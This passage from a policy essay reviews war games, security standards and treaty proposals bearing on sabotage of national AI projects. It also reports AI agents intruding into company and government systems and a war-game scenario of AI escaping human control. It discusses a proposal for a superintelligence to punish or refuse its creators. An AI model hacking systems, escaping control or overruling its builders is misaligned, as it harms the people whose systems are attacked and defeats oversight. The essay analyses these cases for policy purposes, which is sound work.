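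Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs with 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In every run, players tried to work out who was responsible, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible:

- If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
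- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks.

A government that guessed wrong in the first turn would have mobilised against a country whose help it needed a week later. A government could make the same mistake after an incident at an AI company. If a training run went wrong or an agent began attacking the company's systems, the government might suspect a foreign state, a disloyal employee or the model itself. Hugging Face did not know at first that its intruders were another company's AI agents. Rivals that had threatened to sabotage each other would be obvious suspects even if they had done nothing.

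Players in these games found it hard to choose a response when they did not know who had attacked, but they favoured more aggressive and preventive action when they did not know whether more attacks were coming. Covert sabotage would create both kinds of uncertainty. A victim that finds one altered file in its training code has reason to suspect there are others.

Some responses made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. If nobody can attribute an attack, the victim may therefore improve its defences without being deterred from anything. Players also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI before a crisis began.

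### Deadly cyberattacks on the United States

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes three war games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played cabinet members responding to a cyberattack that had killed Americans. In each game, the suspected attacker was also threatening or fighting a neighbour. At the end, the researchers asked the players whether the United States was at war.

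| Suspected attacker | Target | Deaths | Confidence that the suspect did it | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Electricity grid | A few, indirect | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Chicago water plant | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

The players in the Iran game immediately wanted military strikes, and some discussed overthrowing the government. Against Russia and China, players looked for a response that would hurt the attacker without starting a world war. Some players in the Russia game considered moving an aircraft carrier or attacking Russian mercenaries in Africa, but others objected that even moving forces might cause a fatal misunderstanding.

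Players may have responded more harshly to Iran because it was the weakest opponent, killed the most people or was the most clearly responsible, but the games didn't separate these factors. Harding acknowledges the problem and wants to run 30 to 40 more games that vary them separately. The groups were also so small that if three more players in the Russia game had said yes, its result would have been about the same as Iran's.

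The China game is the most relevant to MAIM. Intelligence agencies had only low confidence that China had poisoned Chicago's water, yet most players thought the two countries were at war. China had also begun a quarantine of Taiwan and disrupted American military communications. Harding judges that none of these acts alone would have convinced the players, but that together they did. Weak evidence about who carried out a cyberattack may be enough to convince leaders that they are at war when the suspect is also doing other hostile things.

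Players struggled to decide what a proportional response would be. In *Defense through Offense*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Harding (2026) quotes one who wanted a proportional response "as soon as we figure out what a proportional response is". Most players thought the United States had to retaliate with cyberattacks, but that cyberattacks alone would neither match the harm nor deter another attack. One player doubted the public would be satisfied: "You do anything cyber? Covert? Nobody's gonna know about it."

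Retaliating in kind would also have taken time. In the Russia game, a player with cyber expertise said that attacks on Russian infrastructure would probably need weeks of preparation, which frustrated colleagues who had expected weapons ready to use. Cheaper intrusion could shorten that wait. That would remove one cause of restraint, the lack of a suitable cyberattack, but it might also make a victim less likely to resort to missiles for want of another option.

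Harding assumes that if a foreign bomb had killed a dozen people in Chicago, policymakers would clearly have seen it as an act of war. This is plausible, but none of the games included a bomb, so they did not measure how differently people treat cyber and physical attacks.

### The same damage by different means

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) measured this difference more directly in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*. They gave Americans descriptions of attacks carried out by different means. Respondents were less likely to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack than after other kinds of attack, even when they thought the harm was comparable. Kreps and Schneider assigned the descriptions at random, so the gap in support is good evidence that the means of attack affected people's answers.

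This suggests that disabling a data centre by hacking its cooling system might provoke less anger than disabling it with a missile. Governments may act differently from the public, although leaders who want to avoid a war would find it easier if voters were not demanding revenge.

Earlier case studies, experiments and war games, summarised in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), also found little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. Attackers may hold back too. In an analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Schneider discusses an episode in which some Obama administration officials argued against a cyberattack because the United States had more to lose from an exchange of cyberattacks. Schneider asks whether such restraint shows that other states have deterred Washington. It may also come from a norm against cyberattacks,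 similar to the taboo that some people think keeps states from using nuclear weapons.

The cause of restraint matters for MAIM. A norm might restrain a state even if its rival could not retaliate, whereas restraint based on vulnerability would weaken if the state's defences improved. A state that regularly sabotaged rivals' AI projects would probably damage any norm that had protected its own projects.

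American policy could also reduce the difference. In her testimony, Harding recommended treating cyberattacks that endanger lives like any other attack on civilians and assuming that every cyberattack on critical infrastructure is meant to destroy. The United States would retaliate, by any means, for a pattern of behaviour instead of judging each incident separately. Under such a policy, an attack on the power supply of an AI data centre could bring a severe response. The policy would also cover repeated mild sabotage, which is the most plausible way for hackers alone to cause a long delay.

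### Watching a threat change someone's mind

Real deterrence is hard to study because a deterred attack looks the same as one that was never planned. Tantalus, a war game from Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, addresses this by having players choose an action before they hear each other's threats. Each of three players leads an invented country and tries to develop its mining, infrastructure and manufacturing. Each round has four phases: planning, threats, revision and execution (Sandia Lab News, 2024). Players can choose actions such as espionage or a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack, and may change their plans after the threats, before the actions are carried out.

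*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports results from 394 games with 1,090 players. Threats of cyberattack were less effective than nuclear threats at making players change their plans. Players planning a cyberattack were as likely to back down when threatened as players planning a conventional attack. But potential victims made threats much less often when they faced a possible cyberattack, as if they expected threats to fail.

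The first finding is weak evidence against MAIM, although it concerns threats of punishment and MAIM relies mainly on denial. Tantalus also has no project that offers lasting dominance, and a player who expected to win the whole game with one project might be harder to deter than one planning an ordinary attack.

The finding that cyberattacks can be deterred could help or harm MAIM. A state racing for superintelligence could threaten to retaliate for any sabotage, and rivals who believed the threat would leave the project alone. The same threat could also protect a state that was not racing, making it safer to hold back. MAIM works best if states can deter unprovoked sabotage but not sabotage of a project that has crossed the red line. Rivals might accept retaliation for sabotaging such a project because they would have much more to lose by leaving it alone, but Booth and Reddie did not test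 this.

Tantalus also misses people who expect threats and so never plan an attack. They hold back before the first phase, so there is no change to count. MAIM's supporters hope for this kind of deterrence.

### Confidence from access to an enemy's systems

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider and colleagues tested whether secret access to an enemy's nuclear command systems makes a crisis more dangerous. They ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. The game had two scenarios, one more intense than the other.

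The researchers randomly gave teams a way into the rival's nuclear command systems, knowledge of a weakness in their own, both, or neither. They then recorded whether teams used nuclear weapons, put them on alert, attacked the rival's nuclear forces by other means, or gave junior commanders or machines the power to launch.

Access to the rival's systems made teams overconfident and more likely to attack the rival's nuclear forces and put their own on alert. This was more dangerous than the fear of being hacked, which did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons first. Some teams tried to compensate for their own vulnerability by delegating or automating the decision to launch, which could make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

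Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make missiles less necessary, but this experiment shows how they could instead make a strike more likely. A state that trusted its access to a rival's computers might think it could blind the rival's defences while it bombed a data centre, and so consider a strike it would otherwise reject. Access to an AI laboratory alone might not have that effect, since it does not weaken the rival's ability to fire back. But a state with cheap, capable hacking tools would probably use them on military networks too.

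The result about fear is more reassuring. If governments that know their systems are vulnerable do not rush to use nuclear weapons, they may not panic on finding intruders in an AI laboratory either. But the teams were defending a claim to territory and did not face a rival that might soon become unbeatable.

### An AI agent plays Beijing

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game CSIS ran in July 2026, in which an AI agent played China against a team of members of Congress from both parties. The agent's makers had trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game was set in a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways, passwords and the AI software that manages cargo. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

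The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. When the Americans strengthened their main transport sites, it attacked ports again, along with logistics software and the computer services that connect shipping companies with the military. In the third move, it attacked undefended AI software for scheduling cargo, including the models' training data and inputs. It aimed to buy time while Washington decided what to do and moved its forces, so it didn't need to cause permanent damage.

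This partly supports the idea that a state might value sabotage that only delays a rival. A few days matter when an invasion is imminent, and they might also matter during an intelligence recursion. The agent's move from ports to data also resembles the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. However, a defender with limited tokens always had to leave something exposed, so the rules favoured an attacker that moved second.

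A single run of the exercise cannot prove CSIS's claim that a trained agent can imitate Beijing well, because there was no real Chinese decision to compare with the agent's. An agent trained on past operations will also tend to repeat them, and none of those operations was an attempt to stop an American bid for superintelligence. The American side was assigned to defend targets, so the game provides little evidence about whether it would have retaliated.

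### Players and leaders

Most of these players were giving advice in a short exercise with no real consequences, whereas real leaders would decide over days or months, with their own careers and possibly their countries at stake. Schneider and colleagues argue that several hours of discussion in a detailed scenario make games more realistic than surveys, and that groups of advisers resemble the way governments decide. Booth and Reddie point out that without games, researchers may have no data at all.

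Comparisons within a game are probably more reliable than the overall results. If teams with secret access act more aggressively than similar teams without it, the same difference may well exist among real leaders, even if all of them are more cautious than the players. It would be much riskier to conclude from the CSIS votes that 60 percent of a real cabinet would consider themselves at war with Russia.

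The RAND and CSIS games also mostly show how Americans think. MAIM depends at least as much on how Chinese leaders would respond to an American project, and an AI agent or an American guessing at Beijing's motives is a poor substitute for those leaders. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet in an AI-enabled crisis. The exercises were mainly meant to prepare officials for such a crisis, and none of these countries is a likely leader or saboteur in the race that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

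Some designers also remove the most important uncertainty, which is who carried out an attack. The Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) acknowledges that the game's players learned who was behind every attack, which let the researchers concentrate on other questions.

### Whether MAIM can rely on a milder response to cyberattacks

The evidence supports the view that cyberattacks draw milder responses than physical attacks, at least when few people die. The best evidence is Kreps and Schneider's experiment. In Tantalus, potential victims also seemed to accept cyberattacks as inevitable, and the CSIS players hesitated over deaths that a cyberattack had caused indirectly. A saboteur that corrupted a training run would kill nobody and leave no visible destruction, so it could expect a milder response than if it had fired a missile.

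But these studies mostly measure harm in deaths and visible damage. A maiming attack would instead take away a lead that the victim's government might consider essential to the country's survival. None of the experiments compares cyber and physical attacks that cause such a loss. Cyber attacks might still provoke less retaliation than physical ones, because secret sabotage lets a government avoid public pressure to retaliate. But that difference might vanish if officials cared only about how many months of their lead they had lost.

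Uncertain attribution usually makes the response milder at first. In the CSIS games, it led players to wait for better intelligence and worry about whether allies would support them. How long this protects an attacker depends on what the victim stands to gain from retaliating. Suppose a government gains *G* by retaliating against the real culprit, for instance by stopping further attacks, and loses *L* if it hits an innocent country. It should retaliate if the probability that its suspect is guilty exceeds

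*L*/(*G* + *L*).

With invented values of 1 for *G* and 4 for *L*, the government needs to be more than 80 percent sure. If stopping the attacks is worth 16 because the country's future depends on the project, the threshold falls to 20 percent. It would fall less if the harm from a mistake also rose, as it would if the suspect had nuclear weapons and might use them. In a race between two powers, however, the victim would start with one main suspect, which might have openly threatened sabotage, as MAIM advises.

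Uncertainty about who caused damage therefore protects a saboteur best in peacetime, when the damage is small and could have come from a fault. It would protect a saboteur much less during a recursion, and a state could then retaliate against an innocent rival for a real fault or a third party's attack.

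## Proposals to leave AI projects exposed or to harden them

If intrusion is cheap, each government has to decide how well to secure its AI projects against rivals. Strong security protects a project from spies and thieves, but it also takes away the mildest way a frightened rival could stop it, so supporters of MAIM would leave projects partly exposed. Several critics would instead make sabotage less damaging, and others would replace the threat with promises or agreements.

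### Five levels of security

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
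| 4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and used their views to rate how feasible 38 methods of stealing a model's weights would be for each kind of attacker. The methods range from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Eight are probably infeasible for attackers in the first three levels but feasible for leading states, so in 2024 a project could be secure against terrorists but not against great powers.

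To reach level 3, developers give very few people access to the weights and maintain two independent layers of defence. At level 4, they also isolate the machines that store the weights and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

The scale measures protection against theft, not sabotage. RAND deliberately left out poisoned training data and other threats to a model's integrity. A developer at level 5 could keep its weights safe and still lose its power supply or train on corrupted text. A saboteur may also need to send in only one harmful command, without having to move terabytes of data out of a building as a thief does. A state could therefore try to prevent theft while leaving its training runs open to sabotage, though many security measures, such as restricting access, hinder both.

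### The case for staying exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to have security that can stop terrorists but not great powers. On RAND's scale, this means reaching level 3 and stopping well short of level 5. Delaney lists options for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. One is for the United States not to pursue level 5. He reasons that rivals could then see more of its projects and sabotage them by hacking, so they would have less need of missiles. Other options include building data centres in remote places, making China more aware of the risks of racing, and preparing plans for leaders who suddenly decide to stop a rival.

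Choosing between MAIM and a race requires judgements well beyond security. Delaney compares a nuclear war triggered by MAIM, a joint slowdown brought about by MAIM, and an American race that China does not disrupt. The value of a slowdown depends on how likely researchers are to learn to control superintelligence in the extra time, and on how good a future shared with China would be.

For illustration, suppose the chance of learning to control advanced AI is 80 percent with a slowdown and 50 percent in a race. Suppose also that a shared future is worth 70, an American-dominated one is worth 100, and a war or a failure to control AI is worth nothing. The slowdown is then worth 0.8 × 70 = 56 and the race 0.5 × 100 = 50. If MAIM leads either to the slowdown or to a war, it is better than the race only if the chance of war is below about 11 percent. Someone who valued a shared future at 60 would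 prefer the race even if MAIM carried no risk of war.

### Theft and tampering by others

A government that leaves AI laboratories exposed can't choose which states benefit. If Chinese spies can enter a laboratory, Russian or North Korean spies probably can too, and any of them could steal the weights or tamper with a training run.

The policy also relies on a wide gap in skill between terrorists and great powers, and AI may be closing it. RAND observed that states with established hacking forces spend little on each additional attack because they have already built the tools. Cheap AI models could give much weaker groups a similar advantage. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources and proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level. If criminals and terrorists learn to do what only states could do in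 2024, developers will need much stronger defences just to stay at level 3, and those defences will also keep out more states.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that preventing theft and sabotage could be dangerous, because a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, tolerating some theft reduces the risk of war. The argument is reasonable for theft by a nuclear power that would otherwise feel desperate, but it does not address the risk that a third party tampers with a model for its own purposes, or that a thief runs the stolen model carelessly.

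MAIM's supporters want visibility, among other things, and a state can provide that without making itself vulnerable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Inspectors could reduce that ambiguity without being able to ruin a training run, whereas leaving a project exposed to hackers would let anyone skilled enough to break in both observe it and sabotage it.

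### Preparing to absorb an attack

The opposite approach is to make sabotage achieve less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. In nuclear strategy, a state "rides out" an attack if it can absorb it and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

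Both parts of the Rideout strategy should make preventive attacks less tempting. In the earlier game-theory example, the rival would accept a loss of up to 90 to sabotage a race. If countermeasures cut its loss from a successful race from 100 to 40, it would accept only 36. If the leader's resilience instead cut the success rate of sabotage from nine in ten to three in ten, it would accept only 30. But the same changes make racing safer for the leader, so Rideout reduces the risk of war over AI partly by giving up the restraint on racing that MAIM's supporters hope to produce.

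Resilience remains fairly effective even if hackers can enter any network, because it does not depend on keeping them out. It offers less protection against corruption that nobody notices.

Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, combines resilience with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society to keep working through disruption. To protect its AI industry, it would disperse, conceal and harden facilities and build in spare capacity. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. He wants a state to be able to retaliate in so many ways that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

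If both countries adopted the strategy, each would try to learn as much as possible about the other's AI while concealing parts of its own. Much of that learning would come from hacking, which would make the promise not to attack less reassuring. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, and treats them as a base for further measures.

He also acknowledges that fears could change if a single, profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence. His plan would be weakest then, because a state that expected permanent defeat would have little reason to keep its promise. The spare capacity and backups would still be useful.

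A simpler way to discourage sabotage is to declare that it will bring severe retaliation. Delaney lists this as an option for people who prefer an American race, along with hardening data centres and spreading out training. The threat can work without secure networks, but the victim must be able to identify the attacker, and cheap intrusion makes that harder by adding suspects.

### How far hardening can go

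Developers may already be able to reach level 5 for some purposes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that would run trained models while protecting them from the most advanced states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. RAND judges that developers could build these centres today with proven technology.

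The centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them only for national security and emergency response. These limits are poorly suited to an intelligence recursion, in which AIs keep changing software and training new models. But a state could move a finished military model into such a centre. Rivals would then have to sabotage the model before training ended, which would add to the pressure on them to act early.

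Protecting the weights also does not protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal these ideas and notes that a person can convey some of the ideas in a brief conversation. A rival shut out of a developer's computers could still learn how the developer was making progress and perhaps keep up, which makes hardening less effective but also less frightening to rivals.

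### Whether hardening looks like a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and Khoja object that hardening its AI projects may make a state appear to be preparing a breakout, a sudden push for superintelligence behind strong defences. They oppose only protective measures that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They say rivals would have "ample confirmation" of a state's belligerent intentions if it hardened its projects while rejecting inspections and negotiations and ignoring milder sabotage.

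That combination would be alarming, but hardening alone is much weaker evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is preparing a breakout, and a 90 percent chance that a state preparing one would harden its projects. If only 10 percent of states not preparing one would do the same, seeing the rival harden its projects should raise the government's estimate to 69 percent. If 60 percent would, the estimate should rise only to 27 percent. Cheap intrusion makes hardening less suspicious because it gives every developer a reason to improve its defences.

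A more serious problem is that, even if nobody misreads the hardening, a rival that can sabotage a project today but expects to lose that ability next year may act while it still can. The special buildings and hardware for level 5 take years to plan, so the rival would probably have plenty of time to negotiate or to attack. Governments could make negotiation more likely by accepting inspections before the new defences were complete.

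### Verified limits and off-switches

With verified limits, a state could protect its AI from sabotage and still show that it was not attempting a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and location verification for AI chips. Delaney thinks verification research is worthwhile whether or not one favours MAIM. He adds that MAIM would need good verification to last for years, because a state that cannot tell whether its rivals are complying faces pressure to break out first.

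Cheap intrusion could help or harm verification. Spies could use it to check whether a host was telling inspectors the truth. But the host could also use it to tamper with the inspectors' instruments, for instance to make a chip report the wrong location. A third country could do the same to start a quarrel. Inspectors who count machines and measure electricity use in person are harder to deceive by hacking, so verification could still work even if networks were insecure, provided it relied mainly on physical checks.

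*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* goes further and recommends building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development internationally. If states controlled it jointly, each could halt a project that broke the rules without hacking or bombing it. A switch that worked over a network would be an attractive target, because a hacker could trigger it to stop a lawful project or disable it to protect a secret one. Giving inspectors physical control of the power supply instead would reduce the risk of hacking, but the host state could expel them, whereas it would have to find a saboteur first.

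### Red lines at chips and data centres

MIRI's preferred red lines, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, would be among the least affected by cheap hacking. Satellites can spot a large factory or data centre, and hacking cannot hide the building. MIRI presents these red lines as a change of purpose, from deterring the last steps of AI development to preventing advanced development altogether.

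Enforcement is harder. If hacking could not close a factory for long, states would have to rely on export controls, sanctions or force. MIRI's essay cites a 2023 article in Time in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An agreement would make such a strike easier to justify, but a nuclear-armed target could still retaliate. MIRI also sees promise in offering rewards, such as a share of AI's benefits, alongside threats.

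Limits on hardware would also become less effective as algorithms improved, so states would have to keep lowering the permitted amount of computing power.

### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince others that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call the act that rivals fear "trampling". Unlike the restraint that MAIM seeks, this kind would still let the United States build powerful AI.

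Promises are easy to make, so Patell and Guest look for costly signals, which give rivals evidence of American intentions or change American incentives. One kind is "tying hands", in which a government ensures that it will suffer if it later breaks its word. It might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling on that sovereignty very difficult or impossible.

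Such promises are hard to believe for two reasons. First, the gains from a decisive advantage might be so large that an aggressive government would pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage, then accept the damage to its reputation. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have no means left to do so. Second, intentions can change. A sincere president may lose the next election, and leaders who are content with the balance of power today may want more once they can have it.

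Patell and Guest think restraint is more achievable if rivals are uncertain, as they are likely to be. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to trample anyone. Suppose a rival would risk a preventive war only if it put its chance of being trampled above 10 percent. If it was sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the United States would have to convince it through promises that the chance of misuse was below 10 percent. If it saw a 50 percent chance that the advantage was possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then gain it, the United States would only have to convince it that the chance of misuse was below one in three.

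Technical guarantees may depend on secure networks, though public promises do not. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its models' specifications that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build an AI without this safeguard. A rival with access to American networks might be able to check that developers had trained a model this way. But anyone who could alter the model, including its owner, might remove the safeguard. The rival would also need to trust that nobody had trained a second model in secret.

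### Separating military from civilian AI

Two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain why ordinary arms control is poorly suited to AI. Nuclear weapons require distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. To verify limits on military AI, inspectors would need deep access to a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this an arms control "dead zone".

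They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable. Its members might require verifiable watermarks, special hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to profitable markets, higher prices from government customers, and help with the cost of complying.

Special hardware would be fairly robust against hackers, but an intruder might forge or remove a digital watermark. The larger problem for MAIM is that the distinction does not cover the main red line, an intelligence recursion, which could begin in a commercial laboratory on ordinary chips with no military system involved. A cartel could make some other military uses of AI less alarming, but states would still need another way to monitor AI research.

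### Letting a future superintelligence punish defectors

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes relying instead on a superintelligence itself to enforce an agreement on superintelligence. States, companies and the public would declare that anyone who breaks a broadly endorsed agreement should lose more than they gain from doing so. A superintelligence with roughly human values would know about this declaration from its training data, and could refuse to reward its creators, or punish them, if they had cheated to build it. Developers who foresaw this would have less reason to cheat. The declaration would reinforce whatever limits states agreed on, but would not set any itself.

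This would not need spies or sabotage before the superintelligence existed, so insecure networks would not defeat it directly. But a cheater could filter the declaration out of the training data or train the AI to obey only its owner. Manheim answers that such an AI would be untrustworthy and that building it would be self-defeating. A government that feared losing the race might disagree, especially if it thought obedience was what made an AI safe.

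The proposal also requires governments to accept that an AI may overrule the people who built it. Many would regard that as the loss of control they were trying to avoid. Manheim claims only that a declaration would shift incentives "at least marginally". That seems about right, and making one would take very little effort.

### What governments have said and how they see the race

CAIS AF, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, urged the US administration to build its AI Action Plan around nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. These are the three parts of the strategy in which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM.

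Xi Jinping made a state visit to the White House in September 2026. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert described the visit as an opportunity for the two countries to put "meaningful guard rails" in place. On its second day, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Alpert thought this raised for the first time the prospect of AI taking hostile actions without a political decision behind them.

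The incident illustrates a danger of declared retaliation policies. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by the United States. If the model had entered a Chinese AI laboratory instead, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether to believe an American denial. A government that had promised severe retaliation for sabotage would have found it harder to wait for the facts before responding.

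Chinese leaders may not share the fears that MAIM depends on. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. These are outsiders' accounts of Chinese opinion, and neither describes an official policy on attacking AI infrastructure. If they are accurate, China has little reason to sabotage American projects for now, but it might recognise a recursion late and have to respond in a hurry.

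Chinese military researchers seem to see American companies as extensions of the state. Patell and Guest cite research on their reaction to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that became better than any human at the board game Go. The Chinese researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. The US government has since strengthened that connection through military AI awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If one of these companies moved to level 5 to keep out criminals, Chinese analysts might therefore think the US government had made the decision.
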